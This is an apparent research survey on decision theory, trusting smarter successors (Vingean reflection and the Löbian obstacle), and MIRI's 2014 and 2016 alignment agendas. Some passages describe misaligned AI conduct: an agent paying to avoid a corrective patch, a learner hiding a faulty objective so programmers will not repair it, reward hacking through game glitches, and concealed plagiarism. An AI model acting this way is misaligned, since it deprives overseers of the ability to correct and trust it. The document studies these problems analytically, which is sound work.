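The averages above follow evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's action as evidence about everything else, including what the copy does. Causal decision theory, the academic standard according to Soares and Fallenstein, considers only what the action causes. In the version based on Judea Pearl's work, the agent draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, it removes the arrows leading into its own choice, sets the choice to that action, and follows the arrows leading out to find the effects.

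No arrow leads from the agent's choice to the copy's, so the copy's choice stays as it was. If $p$ is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth

$$3p + 1 \cdot (1 - p) = 2p + 1.$$

Defecting is better by 1 for every $p$. The calculation uses the same $p$ for both actions, so it gives the same answer for a 98% copy, a perfect copy and a stranger.

This argument doesn't need a utility function either. Defecting gives the agent a better outcome whether the copy cooperates or defects, so a ranking of the outcomes is enough. The causal and evidential agents can have the same preferences and still choose differently, because they disagree about what each action would lead to.

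Philosophers usually discuss the disagreement through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds \$1,000. An accurate predictor has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's view that two conflicting ways of reasoning both seem valid. One favors taking only the opaque box, because people who take both nearly always find it empty. The other favors taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds \$1,000 in either case.

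### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein think both theories sometimes pick the wrong action. Evidential reasoning fails when an agent is certain that it will turn left, because the probability of anything given a right turn is then zero divided by zero. Near-certainty also causes problems. If only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could make the agent turn right, turning right is evidence of damage, which makes a good action look bad.

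They also describe an agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a letter asking for \$100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. The letter explains all this. An evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses \$100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses \$150 million. So it pays, although paying can't affect the scandal. An agent that pays loses on average

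$$0.996 \cdot 100 + 0.004 \cdot 150 = 100.2$$

million dollars. An agent that refuses loses \$0.6 million on average, because it never pays and the scandal is rare.

Causal agents refuse to pay for the letter, but a different blackmailer can exploit them. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent \$150 million each unless the agent sends him \$100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The blackmailer knows this, so he releases the virus, which he would not do if the agent were going to refuse.

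A causal agent will rewrite itself to fix this weakness only if it acts early enough. Before someone copies it, it will change itself to cooperate with its copy, since this earns a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Once the copy exists, it treats the copy's decision as fixed and no longer sees any benefit in changing. Similarly, if the blackmailer already has the agent's original code, the agent treats his prediction as fixed. It therefore expects that a patch making it refuse the blackmailer would turn a \$100 million loss into a \$150 million one. In one version of the case, it would pay \$49 million to avoid the patch.

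The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so getting the utility function right wouldn't fix its behaviour, and neither would replacing it with another way of ranking outcomes.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, the agent instead chooses a whole policy, and does so before taking its observations into account. If its policy is to pay when it sees the virus, it will see the virus and lose \$100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the blackmailer leaves it alone. It therefore chooses to refuse, and follows that policy even if the virus does appear.

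The agent also treats its choice as determining the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Against a perfect copy, it compares a world where both cooperate with a world where both defect, so it cooperates even though it cares only about its own payoff.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, builds on this second change. The agent considers which output of its decision function would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on that function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares how much an agent changes its picture of the world under each theory when it imagines an action. The agent changes the least under causal theory and the most under evidential theory, with functional theory in between. In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent that imagines taking one box also changes the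 prediction in its picture, because the predictor worked out what the function would do. When it imagines paying the researcher, it leaves the scandal unchanged, because the scandal doesn't depend on the function.

| Theory | Perfect copy | Newcomb's problem | Letter about the scandal | Virus already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defects | Takes both boxes | Refuses | Pays |
| Evidential | Cooperates | Takes one box | Pays | Pays |
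| Updateless | Cooperates | Takes one box | Refuses | Refuses |

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes all the theories it compares as attempts to maximize expected utility. The usual versions are, but the theories differ in their accounts of what would happen if the agent took each action, and we could combine each account with another rule for ranking the results.

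The hard part is determining what depends on the function, because a detailed model of the world would contain molecules without labelling the algorithms. The agent would have to recognize a copy written in another programming language and work out how its own choice relates to someone who has only a rough idea of how it thinks.

### Objections to the newer theories

Many decision theorists think that defecting against a perfect copy is rational, because the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. On this view, cooperators end up richer because the situation rewards a certain kind of agent, not because they choose well. Soares and Fallenstein reply that someone writing a program to play against its own copy should write one that cooperates. Causal decision theorists can accept this, since their theory also recommends building such a program, but they deny that the best program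 to build always makes rational choices. The reply is therefore stronger as an answer to MIRI's question, which was what developers should build, than as an account of rational choice.

The released virus is a harder case for updateless agents. Suppose the blackmailer's prediction is wrong 1% of the time. An agent that refuses to pay then faces the virus 1% of the time and loses \$1.5 million on average, while an agent that pays loses \$99 million on average. But when the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment and releases the virus, the agent can see that it's out, and refusing then costs \$50 million more than paying. An updateless agent still refuses. Its defenders can reply that blackmailers target agents that are willing to make an exception here. This is a good reason to want, beforehand, to be an agent that always refuses, but it's less clearly a reason to refuse once the virus is out.

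Some philosophers doubt that any of this matters in practice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses José Luis Bermúdez's argument that none of the proposed real-life examples of Newcomb's problem qualifies, but rejects the claim that the problem can't occur. The objection is weak for software because successful programs normally exist in many copies, as Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. The predictor needn't be perfect either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move 90% of the time. If they cooperate exactly when they expect the AI to cooperate, its average payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

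Better prediction can also hurt an updateless agent. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The person knows that the agent can predict people and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found this result uncomfortable and had no fix for it.

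### Choosing by proof

One version of updateless decision theory chooses a policy by searching for proofs, without averaging anything. The agent has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that the outcome follows if its program chooses a certain policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it moves on to the next outcome.

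In the virus case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing \$100 million and losing \$150 million. There is a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, because the blackmailer would predict the refusal and keep the virus to himself. No such proof exists for paying, so the agent refuses. It would make the same choice if we relabeled the outcomes "first", "second" and "third".

The remaining difficulties are about what "if" means. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and the outputs "high", "medium" and "low" score 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that the program never outputs "medium", so we can also prove that if it outputs "medium", it scores 3. A method that uses such statements to choose the best output may therefore recommend "medium".

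An agent using the method avoids this mistake when it analyses itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could use that proof to show that the policy leads to the best outcome, and so would choose it. This would contradict the proof, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But the method needs an unlimited ability to search for proofs, and it works only when a policy's outcome is certain. Against a 98% copy, nobody can prove which payoff the agent will get. The agent then needs probabilities and a rule for choosing between gambles, and it has to assign probabilities to outcomes given that its program does something it provably doesn't do. Later work on assigning probabilities to unproved claims didn't solve this problem.

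*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the right answer often looks obvious to us because we stand outside the problem and can plug in one agent after another to see which does best. An agent inside the problem can't observe how the world depends on its program, and making it try random actions occasionally doesn't reliably teach it this.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Earlier researchers had proposed a program, which the paper calls CliqueBot, that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. CliqueBot is safe but fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a copy with an added comment would defect against the original.

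FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, even though the other's cooperation depends on finding the same kind of proof. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a formal system such as arithmetic can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

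Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. Arithmetic can prove this conditional statement from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate. The argument still works if the programs are in different programming languages.

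FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger formal system, that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against itself | Against FairBot | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
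|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

None of these programs contains a utility function or the payoffs. People use the payoffs only to compare the programs, and mostly what matters is their order. FairBot is wasteful because 3 is better than 2. Similarly, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that two FairBots are in equilibrium, because someone who replaced one of them with a program that defects would get 1 instead of 2.

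A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots will still cooperate if they check all proofs up to a large enough length. They also found several obstacles to defining a best program of this type. The method suits neural networks poorly, because having a network's weights doesn't give us short proofs about what it will do.

### What reinforcement learning converges to

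Training may favour a particular decision theory, even though the trained system doesn't choose one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues analysed learners that estimate each action's value from experience and increasingly take the one that looks best. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy (how often it takes one box) but not what it will do on a given occasion.

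Suppose the learner takes one box with probability $x$. On average, taking one box earns $10x$ and taking both earns $10x + 5$. Taking both is always better by 5, so the learner does it more and more often. But as $x$ falls, the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The policy as a whole earns

$$x \cdot 10x + (1 - x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,$$

which is 10 for a learner that always takes one box and 5 for one that always takes both. The learner ends up with half of what it could have had.

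Bell and colleagues prove that whenever such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that no other action would do better while the policy stays the same. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because a learner with that policy would get 15 by taking both. A causal agent would evaluate the actions the same way, although the learner has no diagram of causes and isn't told that there is a predictor.

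In some problems, a learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, for example, someone must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find them. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so the city it favors keeps changing.

Some details of the setup can reverse the result. If the predictor foresees each action with a fixed accuracy, one-boxing earns more whenever the learner tries it, so an ordinary learner will learn to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility. A learner that assigns values to whole policies also learns to take one box, since it compares 10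 with 5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems.

Bell and colleagues didn't analyse policy-gradient methods, but the standard form should go wrong in the same way, because it strengthens whichever action earns more under the current policy. This could matter in practice. If drivers learn that a company's self-driving cars always give way, they may cut in front of them more often. Giving way can then look good each time the cars try it, even though it works badly as a policy.

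### When a person gives the score

Language models often learn from people's judgements, so the judges' reasoning could also matter. Oesterheld studied an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who scores actions by expected utility, and asked what happens if the two follow different decision theories.

The answer depends on what the overseer sees. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards and scores the agent by it, the agent's own theory determines what it does. Now suppose the overseer sees only how many boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives one-boxing a score of

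$$0.9 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

and two-boxing a score of $0.1 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$. The agent takes one box even if it is a causal reasoner, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer always scores two-boxing \$1,000 higher, so the agent takes both boxes, even if it is an evidential reasoner.

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually see the text but not its consequences, which resembles the case where the overseer's decision theory determines how the agent acts. Developers who want the overseer's theory to decide can have overseers score actions before seeing the results, but Oesterheld warns that the scores will be less accurate and learning may be slower. His proof assumes that both the overseer and the agent use expected utility. An overseer could instead reward the agent for following a rule, such as always cooperating with copies, without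 calculating anything.

### What language models do

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, report that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory on Newcomb-like questions. Caspar Oesterheld and others had found the same trend earlier. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They ran each setting ten times.

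When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as a causal agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which doesn't fit any of the theories.

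In their written reasoning, the models usually mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to decide what the other player would do if it didn't make the same choice, and most assumed it would defect. Under that assumption, with the payoffs used earlier, a score of 60% makes cooperating worth $0.6 \cdot 2 = 1.2$ and defecting worth 1, so the model should cooperate. A few assumed that the other player would instead do the opposite of what they did. Defecting is then worth $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 3 = 1.8$, so the model should defect. Both calculations are evidential, so we can infer little about a model's decision theory from its choice at 60%.

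Other results suggest that the models weren't reasoning carefully about evidence. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized that such a score means nothing, and they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of runs, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. When the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score, Claude no longer showed its odd pattern and cooperated more as similarity rose.

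### Whether a trained policy has a decision theory

A model that works through expected payoffs in its written reasoning has written down a decision theory, though the text may not determine its choice. If a network just outputs "cooperate", we have no such calculation to read, but we can still fit a decision theory to its choices, as we can fit a utility function.

A few choices won't be enough to identify a model's decision theory, because we have to guess its preferences at the same time. Suppose a model cooperates with a perfect copy. It may be an evidential reasoner that cares only about its own payoff, or a causal reasoner that cares about the total. The causal reasoner always cooperates, because if the copy cooperates with probability $p$, the expected total is $3 + p$ when the model cooperates and $2 + p$ when it defects. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty when they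 tried to separate people's values from their mistakes.

Changing the situation helps distinguish the two. The causal reasoner who cares about the total cooperates with strangers as well as copies, but most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. This is evidence that concern for the total doesn't explain their cooperation. But an evidential reasoner who understood the setup would ignore a score based on coin tosses, and most of the models didn't. A learned association between similarity and cooperation explains this better than evidential reasoning does.

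Bell and colleagues' learners show that a label such as "causal" may depend on the environment as well as the system. The same learning rule leads to two-boxing when the predictor reads the policy and to one-boxing when it foresees the action, so calling the learner "causal" would predict its behaviour only in the first case.

Researchers would learn more by giving a model all four problems on which the theories disagree, with varied wording and payoffs. A model that cooperates with its copy but refuses to pay for the letter about the scandal behaves like an updateless or functional agent, and a model that pays for the letter behaves like an evidential one. If a model's answers matched one row of the table under every wording, we could reasonably say that it had that row's decision theory, whether or not it had a utility function. If its answers changed with the wording, as Claude Haiku's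 did, no decision theory would predict what it would do next.

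## Vingean reflection: trusting a smarter successor

Predicting a system's choices is even harder when the system is smarter than its predictor. Soares and Fallenstein think people probably won't design a superintelligent system directly, but may design a generally intelligent system that builds a smarter one or rewrites itself into one. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about its successor. Existing verification methods could show that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an AI acting as the general for a whole war could come up with far more strategies that nobody had thought to check.

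A parent system can't check a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013. The agenda's problem of Vingean reflection is how to reason reliably about a smarter agent without predicting its every action.

People can sometimes trust a system without being able to predict its actions. The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively.

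The problem statement doesn't mention a utility function, and standard utility theory makes the problem harder to solve. An agent that plans by backward induction, the textbook method, must know its successor's choices before it can decide whether to build the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a paper's argument that expected utility maximization fails to reflect the Vingean principle.

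### Acting only on proof

MIRI's researchers studied the problem using agents that reason with formal proofs. They didn't expect real agents to reason entirely this way, but people already use formal logic for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots.

Imagine a program that controls a dam and has a single goal, that the dam never overflows. It takes an action only if it has proved, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. If it finds no proof, it opens the floodgates, which wastes water but is always safe. The program is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It would like to argue as follows:

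1. The successor will either open the floodgates or have a proof in $T$ that its action is safe.
2. Opening the floodgates is safe.
3. Any action that $T$ proves safe is safe.
4. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent can establish the first two claims by reading the successor's code, without knowing what the successor will do. But it can't prove the third in $T$, even though it relies on $T$ for its own decisions.

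The reason is Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate. If $T$ can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose $T$ proves S. It can check that proof, so it also proves that S is provable. Combining the two, it proves P.
2. $T$ can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
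3. By assumption, $T$ also proves "if P is provable, then P is true". It therefore proves "if S is provable, then P is true", which is S.
4. Since $T$ proves S, it also proves P.

Now let P be "this action is safe". If $T$ could prove for every action that a proof of safety guarantees safety, it could prove that every action is safe, including bricking up the floodgates. If P is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to $T$ proving its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The agenda calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

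A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one's theorems are true. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a series of systems that starts with ordinary set theory, $T_0$. The next system, $T_1$, adds axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ does the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent using $T_7$ can trust a successor that uses $T_6$, which can trust one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent is back to $T_0$ and can't justify another. Each successor may be faster and smarter than its parent, but it has to use a weaker proof system.

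### Putting the job off forever

One could instead give the agent an axiom that lets it trust successors that use its own system. Fallenstein and Soares show the danger with an agent whose only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It can press now, or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting seems fine. But its future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

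This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't trust its future self, so it presses the button immediately and avoids the paradox. A good solution has to let an agent trust its future self without bringing the paradox back.

Fallenstein found an infinite series of systems in which each trusts the next, but only about claims that some condition holds at every time, where a computer can check the condition for any particular time. "The dam never overflows" can have this form, but "the agent eventually presses the button" doesn't, because however long the agent waits, it might still press the button later. All the systems in the series prove only true statements, and an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

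Numerical utilities can help here. Suppose the agent maximizes its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Fallenstein and Soares break the comparison between a new action and the agent's fallback into finite checks, so the agent doesn't have to sum rewards over the whole future. For any two dates, the new action's reward up to the first date, plus the most the agent could still earn afterwards, must be at least the fallback's reward up to the second. The series of systems can handle the comparison in this form.

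*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (Demski, 2015) summarizes discussions at a MIRI workshop. At the time of the workshop, existing designs already avoided both the obstacle and the paradox. One of them, called model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself for a subset of its goals. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) extended their work on a theorem prover, software for constructing and checking proofs, to support model polymorphism.

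The designs still behaved oddly. Suppose an agent proves a theorem, runs short of memory, and writes the theorem in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it concludes that it must have had a proof, but under most of the designs it can't conclude that the theorem is true. Some agents also want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code, because they can trust a slightly different successor but not an exact copy. These problems suggest that proof is too strict a standard for trust.

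### Trusting later beliefs

Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues has almost the same problem.

Logical induction, the market in unproved claims, made more progress. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be its probability for claim $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $m$ be a later day. Their result says roughly that, for large $n$,

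$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

Suppose the reasoner now gives a claim a probability of 50%. If it assumes that it will later give the claim more than 90%, its probability under that assumption is already at least about 90%. It also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a certain length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows very quickly from day to day. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the reasoner has a high probability, not a proof, and only for proofs of limited length.

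None of this requires a utility function. But the result covers only the reasoner's own later beliefs. It doesn't cover the beliefs of a successor with a different design, or what either of them would do. A successor could know exactly when the dam will overflow and not care. Researchers have kept working on this, and *Tiling Agents*, a wiki entry on agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, lists a 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" and further work up to 2025.

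### Does the successor need the same utility function?

The dam and the button involve yes-or-no goals, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on a utility function. Having one doesn't remove the obstacle either. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal model, the agent has a fallback action, and a component that it doesn't fully trust suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that

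$$EU(\text{suggestion}) \ge EU(\text{fallback}).$$

Before handing over to a successor of the same kind, the agent again must infer that whatever the successor proves is true. The only difference is that the proofs are now about which action has the higher expected utility. *a simple model of the loebstacle* uses a sequence of agents that look for proofs that an action earns at least a certain utility, starting with the highest amount. It begins with a case where one of these agents fails to trust the next.

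Expected utility changes how the agent treats risk. Suppose the fallback has utility 0.5, and a successor has a 99% chance of achieving 0.9 and a 1% chance of achieving 0. The successor's expected utility is 0.891, so a maximizer hands over control. If the 1% is the chance of an overflow, the dam program refuses, because it needs a proof that the dam won't overflow. But the maximizer still needs a good reason to believe the 99% figure, and getting one may require trusting the successor's reasoning.

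*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers maximizers that know only approximately what their future selves will choose. Any error in that knowledge carries over, at the same size, to the guarantee that the agent won't prefer to modify itself, so with an error of 0.01, the agent might still see a gain of up to 0.01 from modifying itself. This possibility goes away only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

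The utility-maximizer assumption matters more to the requirement that every successor keep the parent's goal. A utility maximizer has the usual incentive to preserve its goal, but so does the dam program, because its goal covers next year as well as today, whoever is in control. But an agent whose only rule is never to lie itself can build a successor that lies. So the requirement comes from having a goal about what happens after the handover, and that goal need not be a utility function.

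*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* claims a theorem that would narrow this gap. A consequentialist judges actions by their outcomes, and it is reflectively stable if it wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions. Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't cover an agent that follows a rule about its own conduct.

Developers may not want a fixed goal in any case, because a system that reliably passes its goal on to its successor will also pass on any mistakes in that goal. They need successors that people can still correct, and proving that a successor can be corrected is different from proving that it keeps the same goal.

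### When models help to build models

Language models already help build other models. According to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), they routinely train on data they generated themselves and rewrite their own scaffolding, the software that lets them act as agents. Systems such as AlphaEvolve also discover algorithms that are then used in the infrastructure for AI development.

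A model can do this work without deciding whether to trust its successor. For example, it might write training examples for the next model without any view of what that model will do. The developers usually decide whether to train and release the next model, so they are in the parent's position. As models become more capable than their developers, the Vingean principle applies to the developers too. The developers also know less about how their system works than Deep Blue's programmers did, because training produced most of it.

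Instead of proofs, developers rely on tests, evaluations and human review. These can show how a model behaves in the cases people try, but not necessarily what it will build. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods favoured versions that scored well on programming benchmarks, assuming these would lead to better improvements later. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. A good test result is therefore weak evidence about a model's descendants, even when the test measures the model's own ability well.

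Proof may still have a role. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs that modify themselves be required to supply a proof with each modification. Such a proof might guarantee, for example, that an agent's software never deletes its activity log. Proving that a neural network is honest seems much harder, because nobody has defined honesty in terms of a network's weights.

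The Löbian obstacle matters much less here, since tests don't require a system to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But developers could still argue that a successor is trustworthy because it reasons like a model they already trust, which is the argument the obstacle blocks. Suppose a model reviewing training code misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If a second reviewer had the same miss rate but independent errors, both would miss only 1% of the flaws. If the second reviewer is a successor that tends to miss the same flaws, both may still miss nearly 10%.

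Developers could also procrastinate by postponing a difficult safety check because the next model will be better at it, then postponing it again when that model arrives. A reader replying to Demski argued that some particular version of the agent must do the verification "rather than passing the buck". The same argument applies to a company that uses its models to check one another.

A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) considered the Löbian obstacle important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research that assumes a fixed top level in the learning algorithm. The rest of the system could still become very powerful. Developers have a similar fixed level if they control the training procedure and the final tests, because they can examine each new model directly. If models take over those jobs, people have to trust a chain of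 models. If each generation has a 99% chance of preserving what the developers wanted, and nobody outside the chain catches failures, the chance that fifty generations all preserve it is about 60%, whether or not any of them has a utility function.

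## How the problems were restated for machine learning

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI wrote a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which set out eight research areas for trained systems. It omitted several of the 2014 problems, including how to trust a smarter successor. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the second agenda, that agenda would help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and descended fairly directly from existing machine learning. The 2014 agenda assumed less about when and how advanced AI would arrive, and MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two.

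### What reappeared and what didn't

| 2016 area | Question, in brief | Nearest 2014 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data don't settle a case? | Ambiguity identification |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system reliably do what a skilled person would do? | Operator modelling, in part |
| Informed oversight | How can a system help a person judge its work? | None |
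| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a goal be about the world and not the sensors? | Ontology identification and multi-level world-models, roughly |
| Conservative concepts | How can a learned concept exclude strange edge cases? | None |
| Impact measures | How can a system pursue a goal with few side effects? | Domesticity |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has done well enough? | None |
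| Averting instrumental incentives | How can a system lack the default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources? | Corrigibility and utility indifference |
| No counterpart | | Naturalized induction, both counterfactual problems, both logical uncertainty problems, both Vingean reflection problems, normative uncertainty |

Only ambiguity identification and domesticity match exactly, and MIRI treats them as the same problems under new names. The other matches are looser. For example, Taylor and colleagues call corrigibility a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives.

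The eight problems are probably missing from the new list because of a division of labour, since Taylor and colleagues describe most of that work as a separate research programme and call it valuable. Their absence does not show that they apply only to utility maximizers. None of their statements mentions a utility function, while utility indifference, the one 2014 problem whose statement does, has a successor on the new list. The successor problem is to combine objective functions so that the system has no incentive to cause or prevent a switch between them, keeps its ability to switch, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. Taylor and colleagues knew of no method that achieved all three.

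### Objective functions in place of utility functions

Taylor and colleagues usually write "objective function" where the 2014 papers used "utility function". They say a system "has goals" if it "is optimizing some objective function". For neural networks, this definition doesn't distinguish the training procedure, which optimizes an objective, from the finished network, which may not.

Only some of the machine learning examples depend on the utility-maximizer assumption. In one example, a learner finds glitches in a video game and exploits them for points, which requires only that training strengthened whatever scored well. In another, a learner knows its programmers would want to repair its faulty objective, so it has an incentive to hide the fault. This is the 2014 argument about preserving preferences, and it works only if the trained network pursues the objective or acts as if it did.

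They keep the term "utility function" for objectives about things in the system's own world-model. Suppose we want a robot to put a sandwich in a room. A person first puts one there, and we record the state $G$ that the robot's model assigns to the world at that moment. A function $\varphi$ reduces each state to a short list of features, and the robot scores a state $S$ by how close its features are to those of $G$:

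$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2.$$

The robot could cheat by holding a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera. Moving the camera would expose the photograph, so features that help predict future observations might distinguish it from a real sandwich. But they wouldn't distinguish a real sandwich from a virtual reality that feeds the robot false observations forever. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the features to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the robot could still find out that there was no sandwich, so the features at that moment should be far from those of $G$. They couldn't jump to match $G$ one step later.

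This design has an explicit utility function built on a learned model. A language model does not compare outcomes against a stored state $G$, so neither the formula nor the repair applies to it directly.

Other areas don't need a utility function. One method for ambiguity identification, "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible and answers only when they all agree. For example, a learner that could be meant to detect either tanks or dark photographs would ask a person about a photograph of a tank in sunshine. Under certain conditions, the method makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But it must start with a correct hypothesis among its candidates, and in 2016 researchers had efficient versions only for simple kinds of hypothesis, not for neural networks.

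Informed oversight is about work that is hard to judge. A system that writes novels might plagiarize an existing novel and disguise the wording. A reader much cleverer than the system could still miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. One suggestion is to train the system to submit a report with each novel, listing the works it draws on. Neither the problem nor this suggestion requires the system to have goals.

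In human imitation, a system predicts what a person would do instead of inferring their preferences. Taylor and colleagues reject the assumption behind inverse reinforcement learning that people are optimizing a reward. They still look for an objective function, but one that scores the quality of the imitation rather than the state of the world. The first stage of training a language model uses an objective of this kind, although the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the text rather than a trusted person who has had time to think.

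### Optimizing less

Conservative concepts and mild optimization both address the problems that arise when a powerful search optimizes an imperfect score. A system that has learned what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples might make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap to produce and its concept doesn't exclude them. A conservative concept would exclude them, while mild optimization would stop the system from searching so hard for the cheapest object that counts as a screwdriver.

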